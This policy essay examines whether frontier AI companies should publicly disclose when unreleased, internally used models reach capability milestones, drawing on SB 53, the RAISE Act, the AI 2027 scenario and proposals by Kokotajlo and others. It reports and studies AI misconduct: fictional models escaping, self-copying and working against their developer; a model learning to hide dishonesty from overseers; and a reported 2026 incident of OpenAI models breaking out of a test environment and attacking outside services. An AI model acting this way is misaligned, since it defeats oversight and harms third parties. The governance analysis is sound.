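# Requiring AI developers to disclose capability milestones of unreleased models

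## What developers keep internal and what they must already report

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can use a new model before anyone else, often for weeks or months, and may decide never to release it. Some researchers, including those who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast from April 2025, want developers to report when an unreleased model reaches a capability milestone, meaning a defined level of ability such as doing most AI research tasks unaided. They worry most about automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the engineering and scientific work that produces better AI systems. How much a reporting duty would add depends on what outsiders can already learn, which varies a good deal over the life of a model.

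### From training to release

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous amount of computation on text, code and other data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Outsiders usually hear of a training run only if the company mentions it or someone leaks it. Once the model is useful, staff begin to test and work with it.

The tests are meant to follow the developer's safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes agreements that also let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. The agreements are voluntary, as is the broader scheme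 for early government access that a White House executive order set up in June 2026. They also assume that the model will be released, so if a company plans to keep a model for its own use, there is no launch date to determine when the government should see it.

Developers use models internally before release, so a model can do its most consequential work when outsiders see the least of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that an in-house system may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, that employees and other AI systems may have kinds of access no customer has, and that the company can apply it to its most valuable problems, such as automating its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that companies often use "helpful-only"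 versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system might read proprietary code, rewrite experimental code and launch training runs. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has set March 2028 as the target for "a true automated AI researcher".

Most of what the public knows about a model comes out when it is released. The developer usually publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, and then customers, academics and rivals start testing the model. Kwon and Casper emphasize this outside scrutiny, I think rightly, because user reports, independent research and press coverage do not depend on what the company chose to write down, and in-house use produces none of them. Stix and colleagues propose that developers also write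 a system card before internal deployment. They list cleared staff and the relevant government agencies as recipients, but not the general public.

### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment, broadly defined, is any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. Stix and colleagues define it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, their definition excludes a model once customers have access to it, even if the company still uses it for research with permissions and computing power that no customer could buy. But they count prompts and retrieval databases as part of a "system", so a released model inside a private set of tools might still qualify. Other writers and lawmakers also count released models that a company gives privileged internal tasks. California's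 statute, for example, refers to a developer's "internal use of its frontier models" without distinguishing between released and unreleased ones.

If a reporting duty covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, a developer could release a model, build a much stronger research system around it in-house, automate most of its own research with that system, and owe no report. Covering all internal use would close this loophole, but it would also include every employee who uses the company's public chatbot to fix a script. The broader duty therefore needs a trigger based on what the system can do, not merely on whether it is used inside the company.

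### The duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law in force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave its effective date as January 1, 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its stricter requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

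AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, contains one duty to inform the public about a specific model. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card containing this information is enough. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation, so internal use never triggers the public report.

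If a large developer assesses whether its own use of its models could lead to catastrophe, it must send a summary of that assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Companies file these summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A large developer must, however, publish its safety framework, including how it sets capability thresholds and manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

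An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for models they use internally. Lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to a copy of California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to align with the California law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register. The state opened its registration portal in November.

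Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers send the same kind of quarterly summary of internal-use risk to an office within the Department of Financial Services, again in confidence. The office has to agree to any alternative schedule, whereas in California the developer only has to communicate one. The New York office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. California's matching clause lists incident reports and employees' reports but not the internal-use summaries, so it is less clear that a federal agency would ever see one.

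Both states also require prompt reports of "critical safety incidents". These are mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk. A jump in a model's ability does not count as an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS.

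In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories meet them. Kwon and Casper find that the Code gives regulators two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes a company's processes at a high level. The Model Report contains the detailed evaluation results and capability descriptions, but a developer must submit it only on "placing a model on the market". Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays in-house, European regulators mainly get the Framework, plus reports of any serious incidents.

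I am less sure of this conclusion than Kwon and Casper are, because their own reading of the Act counts against it. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models in real operational use within the Act. If so, the Model Report would probably be due as well. They describe the key boundaries as untested.

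### Whether federal law has displaced the state acts

No federal law had overridden state AI laws by early December 2026, though there had been several attempts. CSIS recounts that Congress debated and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that an executive order that December created a task force to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections but considers a federal standard possible. New York's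 officials also appear to expect state laws to last, since the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in mid-November.

### Which internal models escape

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules, along with a federal bill, and looked for ways an internal model could fall outside the oversight lawmakers intended.

Some models escape existing rules because no one has defined when research becomes use. Both state laws require a developer's framework to cover how it reviews risk before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could regard a model that its research staff rely on every day as still under development. Kwon and Casper treat "extensively" as the threshold for all regulated internal use. That seems to me slightly overstated, because the clause requiring quarterly summaries refers to "internal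 use" without that qualifier. The practical result may still be much the same, since the developer has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes one.

Other internal systems can go unreported because they change gradually. Outside products have versions because customers dislike surprises, but an internal system can get new training, tools and permissions every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily through February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company's criteria class each change as immaterial, none of them triggers a new disclosure. The company must eventually submit its quarterly summary, but the summary need not include the underlying test data. The EU Code is stronger on paper because it ties reassessment to changes in capability, computing power or tools,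 but the provider still judges whether a change is material.

Regulators also do not know about some models. New York's register will list the large developers, which California's law does not do, but it will not list the models they run internally. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that a system exists. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not affect a system that never leaves its developer's custody.

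Outsiders have difficulty determining even whether a model is large enough to be covered. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and infers that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably too short, because Epoch AI can estimate training compute only for models it knows about, and Chip Dispatch names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, where the threshold is the same. This disagreement concerns released models, and unreleased ones are harder for outsiders to assess.

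### No duty to announce a capability

Suppose a large developer finds that an unreleased model can do most of the company's AI research unaided. SB 53 does not require the company to notify anyone at that point. The finding might appear in its next confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but only if the company has assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The statute recognises three routes to catastrophe: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Automated AI research is not on the list. It would count only indirectly, most plausibly because it makes loss of control more likely, and a company could conclude in good faith that its model poses no such risk. The law requires a public account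 of the model only if the company releases it, in a transparency report that must summarise the risk assessments but may leave out trade secrets.

The enacted text of SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state or the public that a model has reached a named capability. Neither does the RAISE Act. The EU Code comes closest, because signatories must update a model's Model Report when its capabilities change materially, but this applies only if the model already has a report, and the update goes to regulators.

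The amended RAISE Act may let New York require a milestone report by regulation, without a new statute. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, describes the rulemaking authority of the new office in the Department of Financial Services as broad, and notes that the office may impose "additional reporting or publication requirements".

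## The secret superhuman coder in the AI 2027 scenario

Much of the case for a disclosure duty comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over its research during 2027. The group wrote the story month by month, with numbers, so that people could check it against events. The story moves faster than the forecasters' median forecasts, the dates by which they thought an event as likely as not to have happened. All of them placed 2027 among the most likely years for the key step, but Lifland's median was 2030.

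### The story from January to October 2027

OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, largely to speed up AI research. It sells Agent-1 and a cheaper version in 2026, but keeps Agent-2 for itself in January 2027. The stated reason is the safety team's finding that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. *AI 2027* puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, and adds that the company really wants to concentrate on internal research.

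In March, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work, OpenBrain produces Agent-3, a superhuman coder. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that matches the best human programmer at the coding AI research needs, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. People still choose most of the experiments. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the thinking that AI research requires. AI 2027's list of milestones dates it to August, but Agent-4, the model that fits the description, first appears in the story in September.

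The table shows how fast OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods rather than more chips. At 4x, a week of research with AI achieves as much as four weeks without it.

| 2027 | Inside OpenBrain | What the government knows | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments; 3x | A few dozen officials know its full abilities | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini |
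| February | China steals Agent-2's weights | OpenBrain briefs security and defence officials on Agent-2, and later reports the theft | No new OpenBrain model |
| March | Agent-3, the superhuman coder; 4x. **A first milestone report would fall here** | Officials know about Agent-2; the story dates no Agent-3 briefing yet | No new OpenBrain model |
| May | Agent-3 stays in-house | The President and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3; British officials have not | No new OpenBrain model; most people underestimate the pace |
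| July | Agent-3, with progress at 10x since June | Officials fear what terrorists could do with Agent-3-mini's weights | OpenBrain announces artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 |
| September | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research; 50x. **A second report would fall here, or in August** | Officials have been making plans since August for an AI that goes rogue | Agent-3-mini |
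| October | Worried researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4 | The White House sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain; Congress issues subpoenas | *The New York Times* publishes a leaked memo, and the public hears of Agent-4 |

### What a report in March could have changed

A report in March would have told the public about the superhuman coder roughly four months earlier. A report on Agent-4 would have come out at most a month or two before the leak.

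Several decisions fall within those four months. In April, OpenBrain's tests of whether Agent-3 has the intended goals are inconclusive, and the company carries on, leaving doubters to prove that something is wrong. Outside researchers cannot weigh in because they do not know the model exists. The UK's AI testing institute does not see it either, because OpenBrain agreed to share models only before external deployment, a condition much like the trigger for California's transparency reports. In July, rival American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. Congress gets involved only in October. If OpenBrain had reported the milestone in March, the lobbying and congressional subpoenas could have started when AI was speeding up algorithmic progress fourfold instead of fiftyfold.

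Disclosure requirements might still have achieved little. In the scenario, the President's circle knows about Agent-3 by May and agrees that AGI is probably imminent, but spends the following months mainly on security.

A report on the superhuman coder could not have prevented the theft of Agent-2, which happens a month before the superhuman coder exists. Secrecy would not have kept the coder hidden from China either, because in the story Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. The race would also continue. In October, OpenBrain's executives' main argument against a pause is that the leading Chinese company is two months behind, and they could have made the same argument after a public report, perhaps more forcefully.

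The memo leaked in October causes an uproar partly because of what Agent-4 can do, but its main subject is evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A disclosure duty that covered only capabilities would have left that evidence out. Publicity is also not enough to stop the race in the darker of AI 2027's two endings, where superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December, two months after the leak.

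### Why the same delay hides more as research speeds up

AI 2027 argues roughly that each model helps build its successor, so a company that wants to win the race has reason to use its best model for research before selling it. The better that model is at research, the further the company would get before outsiders see anything.

The hidden progress is roughly the release delay multiplied by the speed of research. In June 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the other half. Since computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress is about five times as fast as normal. A three-month delay then hides about 15 months of progress at the normal rate. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress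 every week.

In these same months, the government and the company must make their largest decisions, which are whether to trust the models with security, whether to seek a treaty, and whether to pause. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when outsiders most need to know what the models can do. But if AI speeds up research only a little, or if competition shortens the delay to a few weeks, the public sees most of what the company has, and this argument no longer holds.

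### Objections to the storyline

Sceptics of a fast takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, usually argue that computing power will limit it, because a company needs chips to run experiments however many coders it has. AI 2027 already allows for this, which is why an enormous workforce of superhuman coders yields only a fourfold speed-up in the story. It also says that the events it sets in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times longer.

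The AI Futures Project later accepted part of the criticism. Its revised forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If this expectation is right, internal models would not get far ahead of public ones until late in the process.

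It is also odd for a company to hold back a product that customers would pay for. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so it needs sales. A partial explanation is that OpenBrain earns money from older models while it keeps the best one for research, which it can afford to do as long as it has a comfortable lead. It releases Agent-3-mini once rivals start to catch up.

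OpenBrain's lead in the scenario now looks too large. AI 2027 put its rivals three to nine months behind, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. In the scenario, the models that rivals release in July approach what OpenBrain had in January. If rivals were only two months behind, they could release such models around March, and OpenBrain would face pressure to release something just as it got its superhuman coder. The leading companies might all keep their best models for research, but then any one of them could win customers by releasing its own.

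A reader of the grading post questioned the secrecy more directly. The reader had expected a company to have Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but customers now seemed to get the best coding agents after about one month. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had left this out of the post by mistake. The evidence for the one-month figure is weak. The reader inferred it from the gap of just over two months between two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and admitted to speculating. Staff may have had the models long before their release.

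A company may struggle to keep such a leap secret, and OpenBrain does not manage it for long. Its employees go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies, and a whistleblower eventually goes to the press. Real companies have also been fairly open about their speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asks why anyone needed outside investigators to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

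Partial secrecy, where the public hears that research has sped up but cannot check by how much, seems more realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company and could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

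### The authors' grades and current forecasts

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update that July. Progress varied by measure. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

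AI 2027 was less accurate about how much AI was speeding up research, mainly because it overestimated the effect at the start. A METR trial published after the scenario found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

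The group then began to shorten its forecasts. It had replaced the superhuman coder with a milestone called the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the group's forecasts had shortened slightly further.

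METR's assessment of Anthropic caused a much larger change in November. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8), which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. Under even their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

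All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is close to the scenario's original date of August 2027. It is a large change for Lifland, whose median for the easier step of automating coding was still in the early 2030s in February. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They still think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights.

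The July figure, 75% of the predicted pace, and the November figure, five months ahead, measure different things. The July figure combines many measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. The November figure covers only AI's contribution to the speed of progress, which matters most for the secrecy argument. However, it comes from one company, and outsiders cannot see most of the best evidence behind it.

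The new dates are also less firm than the headline suggests. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why their model had been so wrong. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

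In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck so far that would stop research from accelerating further, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

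## The case for telling the public when a milestone is reached

The idea of announcing milestones to the public is older than AI 2027. In June 2024, AI company employees complained in an open letter that their employers had only weak obligations to tell governments about their systems' capabilities and risks, and none to tell civil society, according to The Washington Times (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, made a more specific proposal that October with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

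### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) suggests that a frontier developer inform the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety plan. The company would disclose that it had reached the capability, but not how. The federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could publish the news without naming the company. Lawmakers could require such disclosure, or companies could commit to it voluntarily.

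Ball gave an example in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic's safety framework defines AI safety levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. If Anthropic was at ASL-2 and became convinced that a new model had reached ASL-3, there would be a mechanism for telling the public. A company without a framework would have nothing to measure against, so Ball said the duty would also require each developer to publish one.

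The duty would begin when the company observes the capability, so unlike California's transparency report requirement, it would also cover a model that is never released.

Ball and Kokotajlo also proposed three related measures. Developers would publish the document that sets out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. They would also publish safety cases, which explain why the company believes its models won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve what they published. Finally, the law would protect whistleblowers.

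### Why they agreed after disagreeing about SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Kokotajlo supported it and Ball opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it about two weeks before their article came out, and they wrote that they still disagreed about its merits.

Forecasters' predictions for the next decade of AI ranged from an advance comparable to word processing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). With so much uncertainty, an uninformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Better information would help it avoid both mistakes.

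Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the information for different reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years, and told The Cognitive Revolution that rules often worsen the problem they address. He preferred that companies largely govern themselves, with private evaluators as a check, and thought a better-informed public would improve everyone's incentives. For him, disclosure would partly replace regulation. Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions from the companies to the government and the public, and saw transparency as groundwork for stronger rules. They might well disagree again, then, as soon as a company announced something alarming.

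Ball and Kokotajlo also both feared concentrated power. Ball worried about a world in which only a few institutions have superintelligence. Kokotajlo said whoever controlled a data centre full of obedient AGIs would have firmer control over them than any dictator has had over an army. Ball considered the AI companies fairly responsible, but said his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not decide the matter.

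Dean Ball, one of the proposal's two authors, has since joined OpenAI, a company the proposal would cover. After co-writing the White House's AI Action Plan, he became OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures in July 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that he would focus on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance.

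### Kokotajlo's argument against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo made a longer argument in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared, and he expected them to wait longer for AGI. He thought their leaders would fear that the public would turn against them, that competitors would race harder, and perhaps that they would be shut down. He also thought secrecy would be easier than in earlier corporate projects, because AI would do much of the work and fewer employees would need to know.

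A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists checked whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He expects arguments about AGI to have equally high stakes but to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

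Kokotajlo includes the White House because even leaders with bad intentions would have reason to involve it. If they didn't tell the President and an employee spoke up, the President might shut the project down. If they had already briefed him and asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would probably see that employee as a traitor. They have no comparable reason to tell Congress, which Kokotajlo thinks could not stop the project without the President. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, though Soviet spies found out about it.

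Events in 2026 fit part of this prediction. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration spent two months that summer restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. This shows that the executive branch can become deeply involved while the public learns little, though it does not show that any company had hidden an AGI.

Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that are easy to notice and fix from those that lead the system to hide the problem. He expects at least a few of the hidden kind in a hurried, largely automated project, and a single one could be catastrophic once the system has broad access and is more capable than its overseers. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined a company that catches its model being dishonest and penalises every dishonest answer it finds until it finds no more. The model may have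 become honest, or it may have learned to hide its dishonesty better. He did not want a few people with large conflicts of interest to decide alone which had happened.

If alignment succeeds, the same small group controls an obedient superhuman workforce, which it could use to seize control of the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic temptation. Leaders who had been reckless might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AIs how to avoid it.

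The argument about power is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on outsiders finding technical flaws that insiders missed. Kokotajlo himself says that researchers cannot yet measure a model's goals reliably, so a thousand more researchers with the same poor tools might miss the same hidden failure. But they would have less reason than the company to convince themselves that the model was safe.

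### The rules he suggested

Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. He also suggested concrete commitments, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

- Once a model reaches a specified score on chosen benchmarks, the company publishes a table of its best internal results on every capability measure of interest, and names itself in doing so.
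- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company still uses internally, so that they can look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees may criticise it publicly without clearing their posts first.

These rules go well beyond the 2024 proposal. People learn from a single announcement that a milestone has been reached. The table would also let them follow the company's progress, and model access would let them check some of its claims. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to tie the trigger to benchmark scores, which would leave less room for choice in setting it.

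He estimated that the rules would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety cases and the search for misalignment. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from more people first. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He had once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race, but had come to think rivals would race about as hard anyway. He was less sure of these particular rules than of the argument behind them.

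The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* also proposes that companies report how much AI speeds up their research, using staff surveys and experiments. METR's later assessment of Anthropic gave the public one such estimate, but only because the company agreed to it.

### What employees and the Institute for Progress support

By mid-2026, many people inside the companies were publicly worried about automated research. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter came out on July 28 and had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Dario Amodei,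 Ball and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

The signatories included many senior people but only a small share of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of their combined headcount on LinkedIn. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

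The letter refers to existing work on monitoring model releases, which would miss a model that stays in-house, and does not ask for milestone reports. But governments cannot control the pace of frontier AI development without knowing roughly how advanced it is. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, made this connection in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Wolfe wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. He argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information. That was his own view, and another signatory could just as consistently favor reporting to officials confidentially.

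The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter in August with *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*. The paper recommends that companies publish much of what Kokotajlo wanted the public to see. Its five categories of information are general capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities specific to AI research, each company's automation of its own research, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that govern its models' behaviour. On the automation of their research, companies would report how their internal models compare with their released ones on every measure, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designs, and how often people review the AI's work.

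The Institute for Progress considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures. It generally prefers public disclosure, though some breakthroughs would remain secret and some information would go only to the government.

It nevertheless opposes a law requiring disclosure of the capability figures. It wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents, along with whistleblower protections, and leaves the rest to pressure from employees and industry bodies. This may be because it generally favours policies that impose little burden if the risks prove small and that do not create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse.

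The line between incidents and capabilities is blurry, though. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, one of the bills the Institute for Progress considers effective for incident reporting, would cover an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A report on such a model would be close to a milestone report, although it would go to the government. The bill adds the condition "when unprompted", so read literally, it might not cover a model that automates research on its developer's instructions, which is how a company would normally use one.

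Support for a compulsory public announcement is narrower than support for more openness. The employees' letter does not mention one, and the Institute for Progress wants companies to publish capability figures voluntarily. A voluntary system would change little for outsiders. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research already depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

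### What the public could do with the news

Some capabilities call for practical defences. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. It quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that people have more time to prepare. For biological weapons, a private warning to the right experts might provide most of that benefit.

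The case for telling everyone is stronger for cyberattacks, because almost any organisation may have to defend itself against them. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Institute for Progress says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. If OpenAI had announced earlier that its internal models could carry out such attacks, Hugging Face would have had a reason to strengthen its defences, although it would not have known which weakness to fix. Sam Altman later said that companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capability levels, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for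 safety slowdown* (2026). Organisations could hardly use that time to prepare if they did not know that a new level had been reached.

The case for disclosure is harder to make for automated AI research, because the public has nothing to patch. The useful responses are mostly political, and a reader who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that they would work. The reader argued that power will belong to whoever sets the AI's goals. If the developers tell the public, the reader said, the government can take control of the project or subvert any democratic process the developers set up, and there is no reliable way to combine everyone's preferences.

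This is a strong objection to the hope that humanity will jointly decide what a superintelligence should do. Kokotajlo makes the more modest claim that a small group would find it harder to seize power if everyone else knew what it had. That could be true even if elections and hearings work badly. But knowledge alone is weak protection, as with the President's advisers and Agent-3 in AI 2027.

An announcement would be much more useful if people had already agreed how to respond to it. The Institute for Progress recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and a plan for officials to consider if one is crossed. The plan would move researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. Without a plan, a company could announce an automated researcher when Congress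 had no idea what to do next. The institute worries that political leaders under pressure might then adopt poorly designed measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

An official report that a milestone has been reached seems useful even if it tells experts nothing new. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought AI progress was predictable enough for secrecy to hide little, since informed people could guess that a company a few months ahead had models that work longer on their own and make fewer errors. But a different reply in the same discussion seems right that, while investors and people in the industry may know roughly what is happening, everyone else can dismiss it as hype unless a credible source confirms it. Someone would have to check the report, because companies also benefit from sounding impressive.

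### Whether an anonymous report would stay anonymous

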